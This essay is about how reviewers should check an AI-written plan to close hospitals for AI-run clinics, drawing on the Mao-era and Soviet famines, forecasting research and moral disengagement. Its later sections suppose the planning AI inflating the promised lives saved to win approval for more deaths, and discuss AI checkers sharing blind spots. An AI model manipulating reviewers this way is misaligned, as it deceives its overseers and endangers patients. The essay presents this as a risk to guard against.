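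Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine from what each level of government did with its grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send elsewhere, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to give back to their own villages. They argue that Beijing would have taken less from a province if it had known the province was starving. It had done so in 1954, a year of floods, when each 100 tonnes of lost harvest was associated with about 28 fewer tonnes sent out of the province. There was no such reduction in 1959 or 1960, and by some measures the worst-hit provinces sent out more in 1959. The reduction reappeared only in 1961. Provincial officials, by contrast, were already giving more grain back to the villages in 1959, about 15 extra tonnes for each 100 lost.

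This is good evidence that the provinces knew by 1959. It is weaker evidence that Beijing didn't, because that inference assumes Mao would have acted if he had known. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, by Meng, Qian and Yared, models a planning system that can't easily collect or respond to new information, which would be another reason for inaction. Fan and colleagues answer that the same system had responded to floods in 1954 and 1956.

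Bernstein's evidence is harder to answer. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated a summary of food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. In the spring of 1959 Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starving. That March he also told a conference that it was better for half the people to die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein reads this as hyperbole, but other scholars take it literally. Kung and Zhou (2020), in *Political elites and hometown favoritism in famine-stricken China*, found that prefectures lost fewer people if a member of the party's Central Committee was born there, especially one who worked in central planning. In Henan, these members' home counties also received more relief grain. Some people in Beijing evidently knew enough about the famine to help their home areas.

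So China's leaders probably had early warnings but no reliable count, and did little to get one. When Mao did want to know, in late 1960, he sent his own bodyguards to their home villages and had them report to him. The head of state, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961. Mao could have used these independent channels two years earlier.

### Lushan

The party's leaders had a chance to correct course in July 1959, when they met at Lushan. Mao had already criticised the campaign's abuses. Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), describes him condemning the exhaustion of underfed peasants in late 1958 and recognising that officials' fear of being called "rightists" was a major cause. At Lushan the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter that criticised the campaign and the false yield figures but didn't mention famine.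 Mao treated the letter as an attack, removed Peng from his post, and began a harsh new campaign against rightists that revived the policies he had condemned.

Over the next year the party labelled 3.65 million officials rightists, and it later said that 70% of them had been wrongly labelled. Local officials saw what had happened to Peng and went on reporting high yields. In 1960 some admitted to modestly smaller harvests, but Fan and colleagues found none who volunteered that there was mass starvation. Punishing Peng thus deprived Mao of accurate reports from local officials as well as Peng's own advice.

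### Ambition, fear and belief

If officials lied to win promotion, a reviewer should change what earns promotion, but that would help much less if they believed their own reports. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that ambition was the explanation. They compared provinces run by full members of the Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who stood to gain far more privilege and power from their next promotion. Provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, which corresponded to about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people.

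Twelve years later, the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article's indicators and its description of the statistical models might contain errors serious enough to make the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the calculation.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already tested the ambition explanation by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in procurement near the line was three times the average gap between the two groups. This design is better because officials close to the line should be otherwise similar. But Kung co-wrote the first study, so the reanalysis is not an independent check on it. Ambition remains a plausible cause, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

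He and Wu (2025) argue in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* that fear led officials to exaggerate harvests. Their data cover about 1,400 counties in the purge of 1957–58, when the party punished people who had criticised its policies. Officials in counties with more victims were later more likely to exaggerate harvests. An increase from 55 victims to 226 raised by 11 percentage points the chance that villagers kept less than a subsistence ration, and raised the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per thousand. The purge would therefore account for only a small part of the famine, though He and Wu think gaps in the records make them underestimate its effect.

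The relief grain is the best evidence against sincere belief among provincial officials. People who quietly feed starving villages while reporting record harvests can't believe the reports. Sincere belief better explains the behavior of followers who had no figures of their own. The journalist Yang Jisheng recalls in *墓碑* (*Tombstone*) that he grieved when his father starved to death but didn't blame the government. He was a student activist who wrote poems praising the Leap, and he thought the death was one family's misfortune because he didn't know what was happening farther away.

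### Gareth Jones and Walter Duranty

One person who goes to look can sometimes find out what an entire reporting system has suppressed. In March 1933, during the famine that followed the Soviet state's seizure of grain, the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones took a train towards Kharkov, got off early and walked through the villages. He spoke Russian and slept in peasants' homes. People told him they had no bread and were dying. He waited to announce what he had seen until he reached Berlin, where Soviet censors couldn't stop him.

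Walter Duranty, the *New York Times* correspondent in Moscow and a recent Pulitzer Prize winner, replied within days under the headline "Russians Hungry, But Not Starving". He thought Jones had judged hastily after walking about forty miles, and cited his own enquiries at Soviet ministries, at embassies and among foreign specialists. About 3.9 million people died in the famine in Ukraine, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017).

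The few villages Jones saw were enough to refute the claim that nobody was starving. Duranty was right that forty miles is a small sample, and Jones could not have estimated the number of deaths from it. Duranty had more sources than Jones, and that autumn he told British diplomats privately that as many as ten million people might have died. But he worked under censorship and needed the Soviet authorities' goodwill to stay in Moscow. A ministry choosing an inspector should therefore ask what the inspector would lose by reporting bad news, as well as how much the inspector knows.

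### Checking the clinic plan's pilot

Reviewers of the clinic plan can't verify everything in it, so they should first list the claims that would reverse the decision if they were false. The list should include the number of deaths in the pilot district but can leave out the cost of the clinics' furniture. Suppose the plan reports that deaths there fell from 1,500 to 1,450 in a year, which matches its forecast of 50 lives saved annually for each hospital closed.

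The next step is to trace the 1,450 to its origin. An official might find that the number came from a ministry database, which took it from records written by the clinics' own AI. The number then appears in three places but has only one source. The records may also leave out patients who died at home, in an ambulance or in a neighbouring district's hospital.

The ministry then needs a source that the planning AI and the clinics can't shape. The civil registry would be a good one if it counts deaths by home address, wherever they happened, and the clinics' AI doesn't also fill in the death certificates. The ministry can test a source by asking who would have to lie or make a mistake for both figures to be wrong. If one person or system could cause both errors, the ministry should look further, at burial records or the logs of an ambulance service that someone else runs.

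Inspectors should also visit without notice and choose the clinics at random, since China's leaders saw only what local officials had prepared for them. If six of the pilot's 30 clinics hide deaths, visiting eight gives about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors still have to recognise what they find, so one of them should be a doctor who has worked in such a district. Nobody should tell them how many deaths the plan reports. Fan and colleagues cite an economic model by Canice Prendergast in which employees report what their boss already thinks when the boss judges them subjectively. An inspector who knows the hoped-for answer is under the same pressure.

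Clinic managers need a reason to report bad news themselves. The ministry could judge them on how closely their figures match the registry's, so that a manager who accurately reports many deaths does better than one who hides a few. Rewards should depend on whether a report proves true, because rewarding every alarming report would encourage people to invent problems. Honest reporters who turn out to be wrong should lose nothing.

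These checks would cost very little compared with a $6 billion reform, but they can't turn one pilot into strong evidence. Even if both numbers match the registry exactly, the drop in deaths could be due to chance. In a district that expects about 1,500 deaths a year, deaths would fall by 50 or more from one year to the next nearly one time in five, even if the clinics made no difference. Epidemics and cold winters would make such swings more common.

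### When the plan, the data and the checker come from similar AI models

A ministry short of inspectors will probably ask other AIs to check the plan. They are cheap, can read every death certificate in the district, and will catch many errors. But extra AI checkers, like extra human reviewers, add little if they all make the same mistakes.

If three checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same false claim only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same medical literature, all three will miss about 10% of false claims. Adding a hundred more such checkers would hardly lower that figure.

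The ministry can measure how often two checkers miss the same flaws by using the planted flaws it already uses to test its human panel. If each checker misses 20% of the flaws and their errors are independent, both should miss the same flaw 4% of the time. With the shared blind spot, that figure would be 11%. Using checkers from different companies should help, as it did for the panels of AI judges that Carro and colleagues studied, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the ministry would still need to run the test.

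Checkers who are otherwise independent will repeat the same error if they all rely on the data that contains it. In the clinics, one AI may write the patient notes, another may compile the statistics, a third may draft the plan and a fourth may check it. If the first records patients who stopped coming as recovered, the statistics, plan and check will be consistent with the notes but wrong. Separate reports from China's 22 provinces also agreed that there was a bumper harvest, but their agreement was weak evidence because the same pressure had shaped all of them.

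An AI checker is more useful if it gets the raw registry entries and never sees the plan. It can count the deaths itself, and an official can then compare its count with the plan's. Withholding the plan protects the checker from the plan's arguments, though not from errors in the registry.

At some point the evidence has to come from someone who knows what happened to the patients. The ministry could pick 200 people at random from those the clinics list as recovered and have staff telephone them or their families. If 2% of the people listed had died, 200 completed calls would find at least one such death 98% of the time. The calls wouldn't show whether a hospital would have saved the patients who died. The ministry can judge that only by looking at what happened in other places.

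## Estimating whether the plan would work

A plan can report the past accurately and still be wrong about the future. Reviewers of the clinic plan can check the pilot's death figures to learn what happened in one district, but they also have to judge whether the same would happen across the country for decades. People tend to misjudge this because the more clearly they can picture a future, the more likely they think it is, and an AI can supply as much detail as they want.

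### Why detail makes a forecast more believable

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable. A flood caused by an earthquake is one kind of flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, reports a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events.

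Each forecaster saw only one version, much as a reviewer usually reads one plan, so nobody could notice the contradiction. The longer version may have helped by reminding people of a cause they would have overlooked, but that can't explain every case. Tversky and Kahneman also told students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of those who saw both statements, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks had made the longer statement convincing, and a plan consists largely of such links.

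Small changes to the question can greatly reduce this error. In another version, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them wrongly gave a higher number for the second. That fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they did both. A reviewer of the clinic plan could imagine 100 countries trying it and estimate how many would open the clinics on time, then how many of those would also find enough nurses.

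Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict that it would play in a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's season record. Perhaps imagining an outcome affects people's general impressions more than estimates they have to work out.

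Expertise doesn't protect people from this effect. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, had experts work through detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise and 158% afterwards. Specialists with an open-minded, self-critical style of thinking were affected most, although that style went with better forecasts in the rest of Tetlock's research. LeCompte, reviewing Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that scenarios of change had more effect than scenarios of continuity, and that more detail made the problem worse. Econlib reports that the exercise also reduced accuracy, though LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited.

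A review's chair can catch this error by asking each reviewer for the probability of every outcome, including that the reform changes nothing or makes things worse, and checking that each reviewer's probabilities add up to 100%.

### How small doubts add up

The clinic plan's benefit depends on at least six conditions. The clinics must open on time, find enough nurses and attract the patients who used the hospitals. Their AI must diagnose as well as it did in the pilot, ambulances must reach the remaining 20 hospitals quickly enough, and governments must keep paying for about thirty years. If the conditions are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all six hold is 53% (0.9⁶), though a reviewer may feel about 90% sure of the plan. If each is 80% likely, the chance is 26%.

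The conditions probably aren't independent, because a ministry that is good at opening clinics will probably be good at hiring nurses too. The plan's chance of working would be 90% if all six conditions always held or failed together, and 40% if no two ever failed together. Reviewers should therefore estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones have held, and then multiply the estimates. They should leave out any condition the plan could do without.

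The chance of success the plan needs depends on what happens if it fails. If failure only meant that the benefit never arrived, a 7.5% chance of saving 40,000 lives would make up for the 3,000 deaths in the transition. But the hospitals will be gone whether or not the clinics work, so failure could also cause deaths. If it caused 1,000 extra deaths a year for 20 years, the plan would need a 38% chance of success to break even. On average, it would save about 8,900 lives at a 53% chance of success and lose about 7,300 at 26%.

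The decision depends heavily on what happens if the plan fails, which the AI's forecast leaves out. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios generally favour a plan's success, which takes a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many ways that are each unlikely.

### Why planners are too optimistic

People tend to believe their own project will go as planned even when they know most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the time they had predicted.

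The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by then. These worst-case predictions were less biased than their best guesses but no more accurate, missing by about the same amount, an average of 23 days. A planner's imagined worst case is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of what usually goes wrong.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. The students talked mainly about how the work ahead would go and tended to blame past delays on outside events that wouldn't recur. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their relevant past experience to the prediction.

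Biased predictions can still be useful. Students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A ministry could use an AI's forecasts to rank the plans it proposes, and use past projects to decide how much to discount all the forecasts. The AI may also be too optimistic, even if it doesn't share the students' motives, because it learned from plans that people wrote and training on approval can reward optimism.

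### AI research ideas before and after testing

The closest evidence on AI proposals comes from research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, then scored the results. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones experts had given the same ideas before they were carried out.

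| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after testing | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After testing, overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. The human ideas then had higher averages on all four measures, but with only 43 projects these differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas by much more than the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

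Si and colleagues controlled for several other explanations. They assigned ideas at random within the topics each researcher had chosen, so the drop didn't come from picking the ideas that had scored best on paper. They let researchers change experimental details but not the core method. Reviewers judged the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average rating. The researchers who tested AI ideas spent less time on them, averaging 94 hours compared with 113, though they knew their topics slightly better. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automated ones to save time and money. Leaving out these six did not change the conclusions.

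The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the gap. When they had only the idea, they often assumed it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once they had results, they looked at performance and noticed missing comparisons and high costs. A reviewer of the clinic plan could make the same mistake by considering how good it would be to save 40,000 lives and assuming the clinics would save them.

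Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and it is unclear whether the much stronger models of 2026 have the same gap. They may produce better ideas, but they may also describe weak ones more convincingly. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) studied how to improve AI research ideas before anyone tests them. A small model both wrote and scored the ideas. The raw ideas averaged 3.9. The average was 6.4 when one version of the method rewrote all of them to be more specific, above the threshold of 6 for a strong idea. Nobody carried out these ideas, so the rewriting may have improved them or only made them sound better.

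### Starting from similar projects

Reviewers should make their own forecast from a reference class before reading the plan's forecast. A reference class is a set of past projects similar enough to the plan that their results can help predict how it will turn out. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, describes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's method, in which the forecaster collects similar projects, works out how often each result occurred, and compares the new project with that distribution. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, uses a simpler version. He compares predicted with actual costs across many projects and corrects new estimates by the usual error.

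In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report on a database of more than 16,000 projects. About 48% kept to their budget, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. In an earlier study of rail projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that passenger numbers averaged about half of what planners had forecast.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from early estimates, so features that people add to a project later count as overruns. That is a fair objection to blaming the original forecasters, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve a plan has only an early estimate. For that decision, it also doesn't matter whether past planners fooled themselves or deliberately lowered their estimates to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues say some do.

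Reference-class forecasting can still correct an estimate by too little. In 2004, consultants used it on a planned tram line in Edinburgh and raised the expected cost from £320 million to about £400 million. The shortened line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million.

For the clinic plan, officials who haven't seen the AI's forecast should choose the reference class and write down which projects qualify before looking up any results. Otherwise they can choose whichever projects support the answer they want. Suppose they find 40 national reforms that replaced hospitals with a new kind of care, and eight of these reduced deaths about as much as planners had promised. Their starting estimate would be 20%, well below the 38% the plan needs.

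They can then adjust for real differences between the plan and the earlier reforms, but each adjustment needs evidence. The AI may point out that none of the earlier reforms used AI-run clinics. That justifies a higher estimate only if there is reason to think such clinics do better. The pilot provides some evidence that they do. Deaths would fall by 50 or more about 18% of the time if the clinics made no difference, and about 50% of the time if they saved 50 lives a year. The result is about 2.8 times as likely if the clinics work, which raises the estimate from 20% to about 41%.

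The plan now barely passes. If the ministry had chosen a pilot district where deaths were already falling, the pilot's result would be weaker evidence and the plan might fall short again. Reviewers should be especially wary of large upward adjustments, because LeCompte reports that Tetlock's forecasters, experts most of all, generally overestimated the chance of change.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

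In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein developed, reviewers imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. Its advocates usually cite *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The paper found that people gave more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain, and that whether the event was in the past or the future mattered less. Klein later wrote that this improved people's ability to identify correct reasons by 30%, but the experiments did not test whether the reasons were correct.

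In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than alternatives such as critiquing it or listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the study couldn't show whether the plan would have worked.

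A premortem may also distort reviewers' estimates in the same way as an attractive vision. If imagining a good football season makes it seem more likely, imagining a failed reform probably makes failure seem more likely. So reviewers should use a premortem to find things to check, and change their estimates only after checking them. For example, one reviewer might imagine that patients in the mountains died because the nearest remaining hospital was two hours away. An official can look up the driving times, and reviewers should lower their estimate of the plan's chances only if the drive is that long.

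### Asking outside forecasters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking experienced outsiders, who know fewer details of a project but are often much more accurate than the people planning it. Outsiders can also be too pessimistic, as in Buehler and colleagues' last experiment, where observers overestimated how long other people would take.

AI systems can now do some of this work. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model running inside a program that guides it through a long research process. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The professionals still took the top four individual places. Adding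 more AI forecasters made the team worse, and all 274 together finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a ministry should choose a few with good records.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), including on questions that often concern one-off events. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation.

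These results come from questions that were answered within weeks or months, but the clinic plan's full benefit would take about thirty years. Alexander tried an AI forecaster on a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, but nobody will be able to score its answer for years. The ministry would learn more by asking about early steps, such as whether ten clinics will open within a year and fill 90% of their nursing posts. The forecasters should see what the plan proposes to do but not its predictions or arguments, and none of them should be built on the model that wrote the plan.

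### Plans without precedent

Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for projects that are broadly similar to earlier ones. The AI could object that nobody has replaced 40 hospitals with AI-run clinics before, so its plan has no reference class.

But even a plan that is new as a whole usually has familiar parts. The James Webb Space Telescope, Ought's example of sound step-by-step reasoning, had no close precedent and worked as its engineers expected. In 1997, NASA planned to launch it in 2007 for about $500 million, but it launched in 2021 and cost about $10 billion. Earlier space projects would have been a better guide to its cost and schedule than the engineers' reasoning was.

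The clinic plan would also expand a successful pilot, as governments have often tried to do. Tessa Bold and colleagues studied a programme in Kenya that gave schools extra teachers on short contracts. It raised test scores where a charity ran it, but had no detectable effect where the government did. Reviewers could collect other pilots that governments had expanded and use them as a second reference class. If they estimated a 20% chance of success from hospital closures and 45% from expanded pilots, they should report the whole range, especially since it includes the 38% that the plan needs.

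A reference class can also be out of date. Anyone who predicted the summer 2026 forecasting results from the previous year's would have expected the AI team to lose by about 20 points. The AI that wrote the clinic plan could argue, perhaps correctly, that medical AI has improved just as quickly, but better diagnosis would make only one of the plan's six conditions more likely. Even if that condition were certain, the plan would have only a 33% chance of working, assuming the other five are independent and each 80% likely.

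## Judging the means apart from the promised end

A reviewer who knew exactly how likely the clinic plan was to work would still have to decide whether the ministry may let 3,000 people die for it. When the promised benefit is big enough, people can accept such deaths before they have really thought about the question. Lev Kopelev, who helped seize grain in Ukraine as a young Communist, described in unusual detail how this happened to him.

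### Kopelev in the villages

In the winter of 1932–33, Kopelev was twenty and worked on the newspaper of a locomotive factory in Kharkov. He and a colleague, Volodya, went to villages near Myrhorod that were behind on their grain deliveries. There they printed news-sheets that praised peasants who delivered and cursed those who didn't.

In his memoir, *Education of a True Believer* (1980), Kopelev compares the party of his youth to a church, with Stalin as its infallible high priest. Production figures were part of the faith. From posters, rooftops and songs, everyone knew the numbers of new factories (518) and tractor stations (1,040). When the Stalingrad works began turning out 120 tractors a day, Kopelev felt elated. The state's grain collection in Ukraine rose from 197 million poods (3.2 million tonnes) in 1926–27 to 464 million in 1930, and he took this as proof that collective farming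 had won. But those figures covered only the grain the state took, so they could have risen because peasants grew more or because they kept less.

In his chapter on the last grain collections, Kopelev describes night meetings where an organiser named Vashchenko called up peasants one by one. Some meetings lasted two or three days, with activists taking turns at the table. Vashchenko told Stepan Dubyna that his land must have yielded at least 22 centners of wheat (2.2 tonnes). He said Dubyna had delivered 8 centners of grain and his family could have eaten 6, and asked where the rest was. Dubyna said that his children were already eating oilcake, the pressed remains of oilseeds. Vashchenko hadn't measured the harvest. He argued that the same sun and rain had fallen on Dubyna's fields as on everyone else's, and that if Dubyna hadn't hidden the grain, he must have sold it illegally.

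Some peasants were hiding grain. On one search, Kopelev's group found barrels of wheat under straw, and grain covering an attic floor. Finds like these must have made it easier to disbelieve the next family who truthfully said they had none.

The harshest measure was called "undisputed confiscation". A brigade searched the house and took the grain, the cow, the horse and the pigs, and sometimes the potatoes, clothes and icons. Kopelev and Volodya wrote the inventories while women clung to the sacks and cried that this was the last food for their children. Kopelev found it harder to stand by silently than to argue with them. He told himself that he must not give in to "weakening pity", and that he was carrying out a historical necessity and getting bread for the five-year plan. After that, he worried mainly about stopping unnecessary blows and making sure the list of seized goods was accurate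 and written in two copies.

Kopelev had come to see pity as a weakness to overcome, and the people he admired made this view more convincing. Bubyr, the chairman of one village council, had survived an ambush. He was coughing blood but refused to go to a sanatorium until the grain was in. Kopelev took such men as proof that the party's orders were just. But Bubyr's willingness to die for the plan showed only that he was sincere, and it gave him no right to starve anyone else for it.

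The delivery figures could make even an obvious disaster look like progress. When the regional party secretary, Roman Terekhov, visited Bubyr's village and got no grain, he ordered officials to take several tonnes of seed meant for the spring planting from two collective farms that had already met their targets. This raised the delivery percentage sharply in a single day, and the district newspaper announced a victory. Kopelev refused to print the same story, but Volodya objected that the rise was a fact.

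Back in Kharkov, lorries were collecting corpses at night, and Kopelev's father, an agronomist, accused him of helping to take the peasants' bread. But the party had already dismissed Terekhov, which helped Kopelev keep trusting it. "We believed, despite what we ourselves had seen," he wrote. He went on believing through the war and years in Stalin's prisons, and gave up his faith in Stalin only several years after the party had begun to denounce him. He came to regard his part in the seizures as a sin that nothing could redeem, not even the victory over Hitler.

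Kopelev wrote this more than thirty years later. He checked his memory against old newspapers, which could confirm the decrees but not what he felt while carrying them out. The long conversations can't be exact, and the comparison with a church sounds like a judgment he formed later. Still, he had little reason to invent his own guilt. Yad Vashem's *Lev Kopelev* says only that he witnessed the seizures, but he insists that he took part. Dmytro Goichenko's memoir, *Krasnyi apokalypsys*, also describes an activist suppressing his conscience. The memoirs are good evidence of what these two men did and fair evidence of how they talked themselves into it, but they can't show how common this was.

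Other believers sometimes disobeyed. In 1932 the party sent Sima Medved, a convinced Communist, to run a collective farm. When ordered to hand over the last of the grain, Medved and the farmers hid two kilos of wheat, according to Medved's recollections, published by the oral-history project Centropa. The wheat wouldn't have fed anyone for long. Medved lived among the villagers and went hungry with them, while Kopelev moved from village to village.

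### How a rule gives way

The psychologist Albert Bandura called this process moral disengagement. In his account, people normally keep to their standards because they would feel guilty if they broke them. But they can do something cruel without guilt, while still believing in those standards, if they stop applying them to what they are doing.

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), Bandura described eight ways people excuse the harm they do. They can give the act a worthy purpose, call it by a mild name, or compare it with something worse. They can hold a superior responsible or spread the responsibility across a group. They can ignore or play down the harm. They can also treat the victims as less than human or blame them for bringing it on themselves.

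Nearly all of these were present in Kopelev's winter. The five-year plan was the purpose, the seizures were mildly named "undisputed confiscation", and he compared the peasants' troubles with those of hungry children in the cities. The party gave the orders and the brigade shared the work. Delivery percentages drew attention away from what a family had left to eat. He told one mother that by hiding grain she had taken it from her own children. He could say all this and still believe that starving a child was wrong.

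An early experiment by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson (1975) tested two of the eight. College students set the strength of electric shocks they believed a group of people would receive for making bad decisions. Some students overheard the group described as perceptive and understanding, others as an animalistic, rotten bunch. Some thought their own setting would decide the shock, and others thought it would be averaged with their colleagues' settings. Students gave stronger shocks when they had heard the group insulted and when they shared responsibility, and the insults had the larger effect.

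Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) questioned staff at prisons in the American South. Those who carried out executions justified them more, and felt less personally responsible, than colleagues who comforted the families. They may have come to think this way through the job, or people who already thought this way may have been more willing to take it. Gianluca Gini and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of about 17,800 children and teenagers and found a modest correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This correlation would also appear if aggressive children made more excuses afterwards.

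The experiment at least shows that shared responsibility can come first and make people harsher. This finding applies to the clinic plan, where an AI proposes the closures, a panel approves them and hospital managers carry them out. Each can regard the 3,000 deaths as mainly someone else's doing. Even if the plan contains nothing insulting about the patients, a column headed "transition mortality" makes them easy to forget.

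### Ends without a limit

The philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin, writing with the dictatorships of their century in mind, thought the promise of a perfect society was especially dangerous. Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that rebuilding a whole society takes so long and disturbs so many people that planners have to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones that would reveal their mistakes. In *Utopia and Violence* he urged reformers to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease, and never to sacrifice one generation for the happiness of later ones.

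Berlin's *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) argues that if people really could be just, happy and creative forever, no sacrifice would be too great to bring that about. Berlin thought such a state impossible even in principle, because genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict. He added that we can be certain of the sacrifice, since we can count the dead, but never of the distant goal. He would still accept harsh measures in a desperate emergency if their aim was near and limited.

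The American Civil War killed at least 600,000 soldiers and ended the enslavement of about four million people. Even if that change justified the deaths, it is a poor counterexample to Popper, because slavery was a definite evil and its victims were alive at the time. His rule is harder to defend when the evil lies in the future. Few would call a government utopian for taxing people today to build sea walls that protect people not yet born, though that plan requires only their money and not their lives.

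Berlin's argument also applies to the clinic plan, even though the 40,000 lives it promises to save are a long way from universal happiness. A finite promise causes the same trouble if it is easy to increase.

### What a larger promise buys

Suppose that the only harm in the clinic plan is the 3,000 deaths in the transition, and that the reviewer approves any plan that saves lives on average. The plan breaks even at a 7.5% chance of success, which is the 3,000 deaths divided by the 40,000 lives it promises to save. The AI can double the promised number by counting the benefit over forty years instead of twenty. This lowers the break-even chance to 3.75% without changing any hospital, nurse or ambulance in the plan.

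The earlier estimate of the plan's chances also allowed for 20,000 further deaths if the clinics failed. Counting those deaths makes the plan harder to justify, but promising a larger benefit still lowers the chance of success needed to justify it.

| Lives promised | Break-even chance, counting only the transition deaths | Break-even chance if failure causes 20,000 more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 7.5% | 38% |
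| 80,000 | 3.75% | 23% |
| 160,000 | 1.9% | 13% |
| 400,000 | 0.75% | 5.5% |

By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who gives the plan a 10% chance of working, and counts only the transition deaths, would accept up to 4,000 of them if the plan's author promised to save 40,000 lives, and up to 8,000 if the author promised to save 80,000. The author can therefore get approval for more harm by promising more, and a larger promise is no harder to make.

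Reviewers could guard against inflated promises by becoming more sceptical as the promised benefit grows. If doubling the benefit halved their estimate of its probability, the AI would gain nothing by promising more. Sometimes this scepticism is right, for example when the AI claims that each clinic will save twice as many patients. But it is hard to justify when the AI only extends the period, because clinics that still work after thirty years may well work for another twenty. The larger figure could even be honest. Reviewers who don't want the number of permissible deaths to depend on how many years of benefits a plan counts need a constraint, which is a rule about means that they apply however large the promised benefit.

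### Trotsky and Dewey

Leon Trotsky thought rules of this kind protected whoever was already in power. His 1938 essay *Their Morals and Ours* answers critics who had compared his methods with Stalin's. He pointed out that many of them supported the Spanish Republic in its civil war, although nobody could fight such a war without lying or killing old people and children. They had therefore already accepted that the end can justify such means. He also refused to judge a slave-owner who uses violence to keep a slave in chains by the same standard as a slave who uses violence to break them.

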